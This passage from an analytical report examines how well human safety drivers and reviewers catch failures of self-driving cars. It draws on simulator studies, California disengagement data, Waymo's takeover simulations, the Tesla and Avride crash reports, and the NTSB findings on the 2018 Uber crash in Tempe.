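The second task made little difference to the average response time but more than tripled the share of urgent failures that ended with the car off the road. Only the slowest responses let the car leave the road, so a small increase in the average, with slightly more spread, makes many more responses too slow. A study that reports only average reaction times can therefore miss most of the danger. But the exact percentages depend on the tail of the fitted curve, where a sample of about 20 people provides very few observations.

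Surprise could matter much more than the second task. Earlier research suggests that people respond about a second more slowly the first time they have to take over than on later occasions. When Mole and colleagues added one second to the simulated responses, more than 75% of the failures on the two example bends ended off the road. The table of average responses shows why: a two-second failure leaves about a second to spare, and the added delay uses up nearly all of it. The extra second comes from studies in which the car asked the driver to take over, so applying it to silent failures is an assumption.

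Mole and colleagues regard their main estimates as a lower bound, since their participants had no traffic to deal with and expected the car to fail. They acknowledge one bias in the other direction, since the simulator lacked the motion and engine noise that might help people notice a real car drifting.

They also found that about 61% of the spread in their predictions came from the same person responding differently from trial to trial, and about 35% came from differences between people. Hiring only the quickest applicants would therefore remove less than half of the variation.

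### Silent failures in virtual reality

A more recent experiment, reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), used a more complicated traffic scene. Twenty-four people from Delft University of Technology wore a virtual-reality headset and used a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. In each of eight automated drives, it silently steered towards a motorcyclist, as if it had not detected the rider. The researchers had warned participants that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene.

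In half of these drives, the person and the automation steered together, and each could sense the other's force on the wheel. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the person pushed hard enough to take over, which is closer to a safety driver's usual position. People reacted much more slowly when the automation steered alone, by 1.3 standard deviations, but part of that gap may exist because the researchers defined the moment of response differently in the two cases. The smallest time to collision with the motorcyclist is a fairer comparison. It was also shorter when the automation steered alone, but only by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.03).

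Shared steering seems to keep people more engaged, but it would be poorly suited to a road test because a safety driver who constantly corrects the car hides the small errors that the test is meant to reveal. Developers could still use it on roads where safety matters more than data, or to help new safety drivers learn how the car behaves.

Participants who reacted more slowly tended to feel slightly more in control. George and colleagues had expected the opposite and are not sure why this happened. With 24 participants, the result may not replicate, but a test programme shouldn't judge its safety drivers' performance by asking them whether they feel in control.

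### What carries over to safety drivers

These experiments differ enormously in how often the person had something to catch.

| Experiment | People | Time supervising | Failures or hazards per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | 20 | 192 trials of 15 seconds | 192, some negligible |
| George and colleagues | 24 | 8 drives of under 2 minutes | 8 |
| Greenlee and colleagues | 22 | 40 minutes | 15 |
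| Victor and colleagues | 106 | About 30 minutes | 1 |
| Flynn-Evans and colleagues | 59 | 48 minutes | 0 |

McWilliams and Ward mention an analysis of an automated vehicle that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles on real roads. At an average of 30 mph, that is once every five to eight hours, or about once a shift. A safety driver in such a car would need about nine months to face as many failures as Mole's participants did in 48 minutes of simulated driving. Their near-perfect record is therefore weak evidence of how well a safety driver would handle failures this rare. The drivers in Victor's experiment, where the failure rate was closer to that of a road test, did far worse.

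Other differences favour safety drivers. They know the car and its typical mistakes, supervising it is their job, and they may have practised taking over on a closed track. People in a simulator also know nobody can get hurt, which may make them careless. The 28% crash rate on the test track came from drivers who had spent half an hour with a system that worked. A trained person with a list of the system's known weaknesses should do better, but it is unclear how much, because none of these experiments tested professional safety drivers.

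Short sessions are a smaller problem for studying vigilance than for studying complacency. If most of the vigilance decrement appears within 15 minutes, a 40-minute drive should capture much of it, and a break may undo some of the loss. Trust that builds up over weeks can't appear in a single laboratory visit. Measuring its effect would take an expensive experiment lasting months, in which the same people supervised the same car and researchers introduced a failure every few weeks. This kind of data is needed to find out whether supervisors get worse as software gets better. Most of the experiments above can't answer that question because they kept the frequency of failures fixed.

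Safety drivers presumably also get sleepier when they supervise than when they drive, and have less margin for error when they take on a second task. They can probably also watch a hazard and still not act, at least when they have never seen the failure before. The miss rates of 28% and 1.3% don't carry over to a team's own drivers, because they come from a different task, and they differ from each other by a factor of about 20.

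### What carries over to reviewers

A reviewer can pause and replay, so Mole's results and the extra second that a surprised driver needs are almost irrelevant to review. The reviewer usually also sees how the situation ended, which removes much of the difficulty that Victor's drivers had in predicting what the car would do.

The vigilance decrement plausibly applies to a reviewer who watches 500 passed runs to find one or two failures. The task is much like that of Mackworth's radar operators, and a replay button helps only if the reviewer already suspects something. Unlike a safety driver, though, the reviewer can stop after 15 minutes and do something else without putting anyone at risk. A team can also mix known failures into the queue and check whether the reviewer catches fewer of them late in the session. As with faults planted for a safety driver, the measured detection rate might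 be somewhat too high.

Automation bias is probably a greater danger for reviewers than for safety drivers, because a reviewer often sees the program's verdict first, as the experts who tested Apollo did. A "pass" label may discourage a second look at exactly the runs where one could help. An easy remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the program's. A team could test whether this helps by showing the label to half its reviewers and hiding it from the rest, using runs that the program is known to have misclassified.

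## Records from public-road testing with safety drivers

Unlike the laboratory experiments, road tests use professional safety drivers, but the records mostly leave out the failures that those drivers missed.

### What a disengagement report counts

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. The reports give the miles driven and the circumstances of each disengagement. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) reports that test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. That is about twice the 4.5 million reported for the year before in California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

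These reports leave out much supervised driving, including tests in other states, driving under a commercial permit, and driving with systems that a person must supervise constantly (those below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale). Tesla reported no test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). Yet all of its robotaxis in the state had safety drivers in autumn 2026, according to the website Understanding Robots.

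The usual summary figure is miles per disengagement. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise. But *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* implies that Waymo's safety drivers in Arizona took over at least once every 226 miles that year, more than 50 times as often. The paper gives no total, but it reports that 27 takeovers prevented a contact in simulation and that for more than 99.9% of takeovers the simulation showed no contact. There must therefore have been more than 27,000 takeovers in 6.1 million miles.

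Most of the gap probably comes from definitions, though Arizona's roads may also differ from California's. The paper counts every switch to manual driving and describes California's rule as covering only certain safety-relevant ones. But according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, published with the 2026 rules, companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Because the rule leaves so much room for interpretation, the figures can't be used to rank companies, and California DMV says they aren't meant to be. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams report different things.

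Even with a uniform reporting rule, the count of takeovers wouldn't give a detection rate, because the reports would still omit missed failures that ended harmlessly. They would also include takeovers when nothing had failed, such as when a cautious driver takes over from a car that was about to brake anyway.

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro, another self-driving company, averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Nuro's software may have become worse, but testing on harder streets or telling safety drivers to take over sooner could produce the same drop.

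The 2025 figures may be the last full set, because the rules that California adopted in April 2026 abolish the disengagement report. The department concluded that the report did not provide "meaningful safety insights". The new rules count a takeover only if a malfunction or degradation prevented the software from driving reliably. This excludes routine takeovers, but the company has to decide whether the software malfunctioned. A takeover might not count if the car misjudged a cyclist while all its systems were working.

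Another new measure, hard braking, depends less on judgement. Under the version proposed in February 2026, companies would have to report braking that exceeded 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cut the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second. This would apply only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. The measure would capture hard braking by the software or the safety driver, but not a takeover in which the driver steered around the danger instead of braking hard.

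### Rerunning a takeover

Counterfactual simulation estimates which takeovers mattered. Waymo's version, as the 2020 paper describes it, has five steps.

1. Engineers take the car's log up to the moment of the takeover, including its position, speed and sensor readings.
2. They feed the log to the driving software and simulate the next few seconds as if nobody had intervened. Waymo used the software version that the car was running at the time, because a later one might have learned from the incident.
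3. A program checks whether the simulated car would overlap with the recorded position of any other road user. If it would not, the takeover counts as having prevented no contact.
4. If there is an overlap, a model replaces the other road user's recorded movement with an estimate of how they would have reacted to the software.
5. If the two still touch, the takeover counts as having prevented a contact, and engineers estimate how severe it would have been.

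The paper explains the fourth step with a hypothetical pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The software slows the car, but the safety driver can see that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the vehicle behind never has to brake. If engineers rerun the event without the takeover but replay the vehicle behind exactly as recorded, that vehicle hits the back of the test car. A real driver would probably have slowed down too, so the engineers have to model that reaction.

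### What Waymo's safety drivers prevented in 2019

The paper covers 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. It includes every contact, however slight, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

Its headline is 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Two of the 29 also happened on the road, but in a milder form than the simulation predicted without a takeover. One of the 18 involved a driverless car. Cars with safety drivers therefore had 19 actual contacts, and the simulation suggests that the drivers prevented another 27. Their share of prevented contacts is

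$$\frac{27}{27 + 19} \approx 59\%$$

With so few events, the true share could plausibly be from 44% to 72%, even if every simulation was right. The share also varied greatly by type of contact. The table uses the paper's own split into 18 and 29.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles collide while turning or crossing | 1 | 14 |
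| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the stopped car | 1 | 2 |

A safety driver can do very little about a car that hits them from behind. In 8 of the 14 actual rear-end contacts, the Waymo car was standing still. If rear-end contacts are excluded, the drivers prevented between 81% and 87% of the remaining contacts. This is a range because the paper doesn't give the categories of the two milder contacts. However, dropping a category after seeing the data can easily improve a result, and some rear-end collisions start when the car in front slows down unexpectedly.

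Neither figure is a detection rate for software failures, because nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user. In one simulated case, a vehicle came towards the Waymo car at night on the wrong side of the road. The software braked to a stop in its lane, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Few people would call that a software defect, although the safety driver did better. In four other simulated cases, somebody tried to pass the Waymo car on the right as it slowed to turn right. The software turned anyway, which looks more like a failure. The figures also leave out failures that would not have caused a contact, such as running a red light at an empty junction.

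Safety drivers prevented only about one contact per 226,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, a full-time driver would take almost four years to prevent one. Drivers took over at least 1,000 times for each contact they prevented, but most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so the others weren't necessarily false alarms.

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had made a similar estimate in California for September 2014 to November 2015. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) reports that Google simulated 69 takeovers started by safety drivers and found that 13 would have ended in a collision. That is 19% of takeovers, compared with less than 0.1% in the later paper. The share is higher mainly because Google included only takeovers it considered necessary for safety.

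Google's cars also had nine actual crashes in that period, so by the same calculation its drivers prevented 13 of 22, or 59% again. Actual and prevented contacts together had fallen from about 52 per million miles to about 8 by 2019. In seven of Google's nine crashes, as in most of Waymo's, one vehicle ran into the back of another. The share that drivers failed to prevent therefore depends heavily on how often other people hit the test car from behind, and is a poor measure of attention. The locations and definitions of a crash also differed, and with 22 events the earlier share could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 77%. The matching percentages are therefore weak evidence that safety drivers stayed equally alert while the software became much better, which would contradict Koopman and Osyk's argument that supervision gets harder.

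### How much depends on the simulated drivers

Waymo's reaction models give one response to each situation. The paper describes this as a choice for the sake of transparency and simplicity, and acknowledges that real people differ in reaction time and attention. If $p_i$ is the chance that takeover $i$ prevented a contact, given all the ways the other person might have reacted, the expected number of prevented contacts is

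$$E = \sum_i p_i$$

A model that assumes every driver responds in the same way rounds each collision probability $p_i$ to 0 or 1. Suppose safety drivers took over in 50 situations where, without the takeover, only the slowest-reacting fifth of drivers would have crashed. A model of a typical driver would predict no collisions, but the expected number is 50 × 0.2 = 10.

This could matter a good deal with more than 27,000 takeovers. If the takeovers that the simulation cleared had an average chance of 0.1% of preventing a contact, they would add about 27 more prevented contacts, and the drivers' share would rise from 59% to 74%. If instead half of the 27 simulated contacts would not really have happened, the share would fall to about 42%.

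Waymo may also have undercounted simulated collisions because it modelled other people's reactions only when the simulated car overlapped with somebody's recorded position. People in the recording were reacting to the safety driver, and a few might have moved into the car's path if the software had stayed in control. A check against their recorded positions would miss any resulting collisions.

Waymo wrote the driving software, built the reaction models and decided what counted as a contact. A lower count of simulated contacts makes the software look safer and the safety drivers less useful. Waymo published the paper partly to build public confidence in automated cars, so any bias more likely lowered the count, which would make 59% an underestimate. Readers can't check this because the models are proprietary.

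Waymo also had a practical reason to get the answer right, because it compared collision rates from these reruns with those of human drivers when deciding whether a car was ready to drive alone. It used track tests to confirm that simulated cars braked like real ones, which supports the second step of the method but not the fourth. An outside team could test the fourth step by rerunning a sample of takeovers with its own reaction model and counting how many results change.

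### When the software might have coped

Rerunning a takeover in simulation can also suggest that it was unnecessary. In *VP-AutoTest*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese test platform that combines real cars with simulated traffic. When a safety driver takes over, the platform sends the scene to a traffic simulator, where the self-driving software continues driving. They call this parallel deduction.

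Cui and colleagues give one example of a car turning left at a T-junction across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The safety driver took over, slowed down and let the other vehicle go first, at 19 km/h. In the simulation, the software turned first and braked less, and the other vehicle slowed down to let it through. They conclude that the takeover was inappropriate.

That conclusion depends on the oncoming driver giving way. In another test on the same platform, with different driving software, a vehicle that researchers had programmed to be aggressive was going straight and sped up from 9 to 12 km/h to get through before a car turning left. Some real drivers do the same. A safety driver who can't tell whether an oncoming driver will give way is right to brake, even if braking usually turns out to be unnecessary.

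The platform's accuracy checks are inconclusive. Cui and colleagues compared its trajectories with real drives and found a correlation of 0.989 for left turns like this one. But they first aligned the simulated and real drives by stretching and compressing time. This can hide small differences in timing, which matter because timing decides which car goes first. The comparison also didn't test whether the simulator can predict what would have happened without a takeover.

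Cui and colleagues cite earlier statistics in which drivers started 77% of takeovers, and they treat the figure as a sign that people intervene too much. But only the driver can start a takeover when the software doesn't detect its own failure, so the 77% must include some of the most valuable interventions as well as unnecessary ones. Platforms like this could be very useful for separating the two if a team reran every takeover in a test programme, rather than a single example, and reported the share that the software would have handled.

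### Reaction times in California

Dixit and colleagues also analysed how quickly safety drivers responded. California defined reaction time as the time between the car alerting the driver to a failure and the driver taking control. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times. Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds across 165 system failures, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds across 487.

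These averages don't include the time a person needs to notice a failure without an alert. UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a simulator study in which the chance of a collision was 6% with a warning and up to 52% without one.

The averages also don't show how slow some responses were. The standard deviation at Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, more than the mean. Reaction times can't be negative, so at least one must have been about 1.8 seconds or longer, and some were probably much longer.

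Drivers' reaction times rose slightly as Mercedes-Benz and Google accumulated test miles. The correlations were statistically significant but weak, at 0.122 (p = 0.007) and 0.161 (p = 0.029) respectively, so miles explain only about 1.5% and 2.6% of the variation. Dixit and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust, which fits the argument that people pay less attention to better software. But the analysis used each company's total miles, not each driver's experience, so new drivers, different roads or less urgent alerts could also explain the trend.

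They also think trust affected the takeover counts. Months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more takeovers started by drivers, with a correlation of 0.73. A difficult month could easily increase both without any change in trust. If the calculation combines the two companies, as it appears to, the difference between them could produce much of the correlation, since Google averaged about 1 disengagement per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz about 980.

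### Crashes with a monitor aboard

A crash report records an event that a safety driver didn't prevent. In the United States, the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. Tesla at first withheld the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in Austin as confidential, then released them in 2026. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces all 17 descriptions. Every car had what Tesla calls a safety monitor aboard.

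| Cause, as labelled in Alvarez's list | Crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user | 8 | A truck drove into the back of a car at a stop sign |
| Tesla's software | 7 | The car reversed into an electricity pole at 1 mph |
| Tesla's remote operator | 2 | The operator drove the car into a metal fence at 8 mph |

The monitor could probably have done little in the first group, since six of the eight cars were standing still. The seven software crashes are more informative. In five of them, the car hit a stationary object: a pole, a parked tow truck, a chain, a kerb and a trailer hitch. A monitor looking in the right direction might have stopped the car, although the clearance beside a mirror is hard to judge. None of the 17 descriptions mentions the monitor braking or steering.

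In the other two crashes, human help caused the damage. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. The July 2025 crash into the fence also followed a request for help, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, notes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Takeovers that end safely don't produce crash reports, so this would be true even if operators had completed thousands of others safely.

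NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, whose self-driving taxis carry passengers for Uber, in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety driver at the wheel. Only one crash report mentioned that the safety driver had tried to intervene (Jones, 2026, *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*). Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and hit stationary objects. Avride says that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users set off many of the crashes (*Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*).

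The software was at least partly at fault. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 because they might change lanes without yielding. The safety drivers evidently didn't always stop this, but nobody outside the company can calculate how often they did, because the crash reports would be the same whether they prevented 4 other crashes (20% of the total) or 1,600 (99%). A regulator could narrow this range by asking for recordings of all takeovers in the weeks before each crash.

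### Why crash rates with and without a monitor don't compare

In *Tesla's Robotaxis are already crashing in Austin*, published in late 2025, Jacobs gave a higher crash rate for Tesla's supervised cars (one crash per 62,500 miles) than for Waymo's driverless cars (one per 98,600 miles).

The Tesla figure is based on four crashes since September but all 250,000 miles since the service began in June. Alvarez's list has seven crashes by the end of September, or one per 36,000 miles. But many of Tesla's crashes were not its software's fault. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one per 57,000 miles, but only seven of the crashes on Alvarez's list up to then were software contacts, or about one per 114,000 miles. Changing the definition of a crash can therefore double the number of miles per crash.

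A comparison within one company would still be misleading if the software had changed. In an invented example, an early version has 20 dangerous failures per million miles, and its safety drivers catch 80% of them, which leaves 4 crashes. Two years later, the company removes the drivers from a version with only 2 dangerous failures per million miles, and all of these end in a crash. The crash rate with safety drivers is twice the rate without them, although they were preventing four crashes out of five. In the notation of the earlier formula,

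$$\frac{R_{\text{supervised}}}{R_{\text{driverless}}} = \frac{f_{\text{old}}\,u}{f_{\text{new}}} = \frac{20 \times 0.2}{2} = 2$$

We can't estimate $u$, the share of failures that the drivers miss, from the crash rates without knowing how much the software improved. Companies usually remove the safety driver only when they judge the software ready, and California requires them to test with a safety driver first, so driverless miles tend to come from better software.

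They may also come from easier roads. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes eight crashes in August and September 2026 involving the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Four involved cars in the Austin robotaxi service, one with a monitor aboard. These crashes happened at 5 mph or less and injured no one. The other four involved cars with test drivers. One of these happened at 53 mph on a highway, and two caused minor injuries. Tesla was using test drivers to test the car at higher speeds and in cities where it had no permit to run driverless cars, so the drivers probably didn't make the cars more dangerous.

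The two groups also appear in separate federal datasets, because Tesla reports cars with test drivers under the category for driver assistance. Anyone who searched only the file for automated driving systems would miss the faster crashes and both injuries. Tesla also excludes miles with monitors from its own safety figures, which show no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October 2026. Waymo likewise bases its published safety record on miles without a human driver, which totaled 271.3 million by June 2026. These figures help in judging the driverless service, but they include no supervised group for comparison.

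Even Waymo's 2020 paper, which covers one company in one area, can't support a comparison between driving with and without safety drivers. It reports one actual contact per 321,000 miles with safety drivers and one contact in 65,000 miles without them. The second rate is nearly five times the first, but it comes from a single event, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Waymo was candid in extending the driverless period to September 2020 specifically to include that crash, but choosing the end date this way tends to overstate the rate.

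A company could avoid most of these problems by taking cars already cleared for driverless service and randomly assigning monitors to half of them. Both groups would then have the same software, routes and reporting rules. If contacts were as common as in Waymo's 2019 data and monitors prevented 59% of them, each group would need a little over 4 million miles to make the difference reasonably clear. Current software probably has fewer contacts, so the trial would need more miles, but a fleet of Waymo's size could drive them. The trial would not be suitable for an early version of the software, because half the cars would have no monitor to stop them.

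## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the safeguards for safety drivers since

Crash reports rarely describe what the safety driver was doing. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an exception because the car logged its own decisions and filmed its driver. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from both recordings. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

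| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane |
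| 1.5 | 44 mph | She becomes an unknown object partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | She becomes a bicycle in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The safety driver starts to steer |

The sensors tracked the woman throughout, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It then predicted that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, but it had no similar rule for a person crossing between junctions. For four seconds, the car tracked her walking towards its lane without predicting that she would enter it.

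### The braking that Uber delayed or switched off

Uber was concerned that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software waited one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to act, but the software didn't alert the driver. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact.

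Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph with that limit, or to about 17 mph if the full 7 metres per second squared had applied immediately. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which gives an impact speed of about 23 mph in the same calculation.

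The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down considerably. Uber solved both problems within about nine months of the crash, so it could probably have kept this protection if that had been a priority.

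### How long the safety driver had

The safety driver had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip, and her account streamed a television show throughout. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log recorded no interaction.

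An attentive driver might not have seen the woman until the car came out of a bend, 74 metres from the point of impact. If $D$ is that distance, $v$ is the car's speed and $b$ is its braking, the time available before the driver has to brake is

$$t = \frac{D - v^2/2b}{v}$$

The driver had 2.6 seconds to start braking and still stop before hitting the pedestrian, assuming a speed of 20 metres per second and the braking of 9 metres per second squared that police found possible there. A driver who saw the pedestrian when the radar first detected her, 107 metres away, would have had 4.2 seconds. NTSB puts these times at 1.9 and 3.5 seconds, apparently by subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. This slightly understates the time available, because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact.

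The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This seems right, although 2.6 seconds is not long to notice a pedestrian in dark clothes and decide that the car won't brake. Braking could have helped even if the car didn't stop in time, because slowing it would have given her more time to get out of its path.

Whether the driver caught a failure would have depended on when it happened, so the 34% is not a miss rate. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, but only seven of those glances lasted 3 seconds or more. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Nobody was crossing then, so that lapse would not have appeared in the crash or disengagement records.

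### Cause, responsibility and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also faulted Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against driver complacency, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

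About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until then, a second person sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet, gave both jobs to the driver and used the change to put more cars on the road. A second person might have missed the pedestrian while typing, but would almost certainly have noticed that the driver was streaming a television show.

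Uber also had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, then dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It usually checked recordings only after somebody reported a possible violation, so 18 is a minimum and a poor measure of how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash, though she had received an award for her overall performance a few months earlier.

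The NTSB called the safety driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. This is plausible because she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. But she had set up the phone before the trip began, which looks more like a deliberate breach of the rules than attention fading with experience. Comparing video from her first and last weeks would have better tested whether she had become complacent.

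Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The outcome of the criminal case doesn't show which safeguard would have prevented the crash most reliably.

The crash shows how protections can fail together when each relies on another. The software delayed braking partly because Uber expected the driver to act, and the driver stopped watching a car that usually needed no help. One crash, investigated because somebody died, can't show how often this happens on ordinary shifts.

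### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different rules:

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | 1 | 2 |
| Driver camera | Recorded, with occasional checks | Also alerted the driver and a supervisor |
| Maximum time in the driver's seat | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |
| Required break | After 4.5 hours at most | After 2 hours |
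| Top speed in automated mode | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |

Uber made these changes together, and it also rewrote much of the software and initially limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Even a perfect record afterwards couldn't have shown which change helped. The published support for each safeguard is also limited to observation, interviews, research on other tasks and expert recommendations. None of the company documents or studies discussed below measured a reduction in the share of software failures that safety drivers missed.

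### A second person in the car

Waymo's experience suggests that two people in a test car are more likely to miss the same failures than they would be if their misses were unrelated. If each missed 20% of failures independently, both would miss only 4%. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) describes what the company learned from observing its safety drivers and listening to them. The person in the passenger seat couldn't see the driver's face clearly and was sometimes busy with other work. Drivers were reluctant to report a tired colleague and timed extra breaks to suit each other. They also tended to assume that everything was fine until the other person spoke up.

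These problems would have to be severe to make two people worse than one. If a lone driver misses 20% of failures, each member of a pair could miss up to about 45% before the pair did worse, again assuming that their misses are unrelated. In practice, both may get tired at the same time, and the passenger may only be able to shout a warning, which takes up some of the few seconds available.

Waymo's objections to having a second person in the car mostly concern drowsiness. A passenger may be unable to see the driver's eyelids but can still notice the driver using a phone. Waymo recommends that new drivers start in pairs and later qualify to work alone, which also saves the company a second salary. Favaro and colleagues don't report how many failures single drivers and pairs missed, so their evidence supports adding other safeguards more strongly than it supports removing the second person.

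### Cameras that watch the driver

Uber's new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Whether it could have prevented the Tempe crash depends on the exact delay before the chime. The driver looked down 6 seconds before the impact, and she had to brake hard at least 1.1 seconds before it to stop fully. A chime after 3 seconds would have left her 1.9 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. A chime after 5 seconds would have come too late for her to stop fully.

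The camera could have helped more earlier in the trip. With a 3-second setting, the driver's seven long glances in the last three minutes would have triggered repeated alerts and reports to a supervisor, who might have ended the drive. Uber's old camera recorded the same behaviour, but the company had no routine for acting on it.

Waymo's framework uses people to check its automated drowsiness detection. When the camera detects possible drowsiness, the system alerts the driver with signals such as a tone, a vibrating seat and a flashing light. Several trained raters then judge the video independently. They also make routine checks, and they can't tell which clips the program has flagged, which guards against automation bias. Favaro and colleagues still call for more research on how accurate and effective such methods are when people supervise automated cars.

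The company's interest in fatigue goes back to tests in 2012 and 2013. Google employees with two hours of training supervised a car that could stay in its lane on freeways. They knew the company was monitoring them, but some still used personal devices, and a few fell asleep. By the end of the programme, every participant had clearly been inattentive at some point. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, but only 11% of those shorter than 15 minutes.

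This comparison overstates how quickly attention fades, because a longer session gives the driver more time to do something careless. If the chance per minute stayed constant, a session four times as long as one with an 11% risk would have a 37% risk. It would have to be about nine times as long to reach 66%. Some of the long sessions may have been that long, so the figures are compatible with anything from no decline in attention to a steep one. They also measure careless behaviour, not how many failures the employees missed.

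Cameras that measure only eye direction can't show whether a driver understands the scene. To get closer to measuring that, *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, a study from Sydney, compared the direction of the driver's head with the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Seven people took turns as the safety driver and completed 25 laps of an urban route. At a busy T-junction, a program calculated how many of the detected road users the driver had faced, counting those at the edge of view as half. It classified attention as low on 10 laps and regular on 15.

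The 10 low-attention laps don't show that anybody was dangerously inattentive. The program used k-means clustering, which sorts data into a fixed number of groups, and the researchers chose two, so it would have produced a lower group even if all seven people had watched the road carefully. The program also gave a parked car as much importance as a moving one and didn't track people's eyes. The researchers observed that attention gradually fell as people became used to the technology, which fits the theory of complacency. To find out whether a low score predicts missed failures, they would need to score drivers during failures that some catch and others miss.

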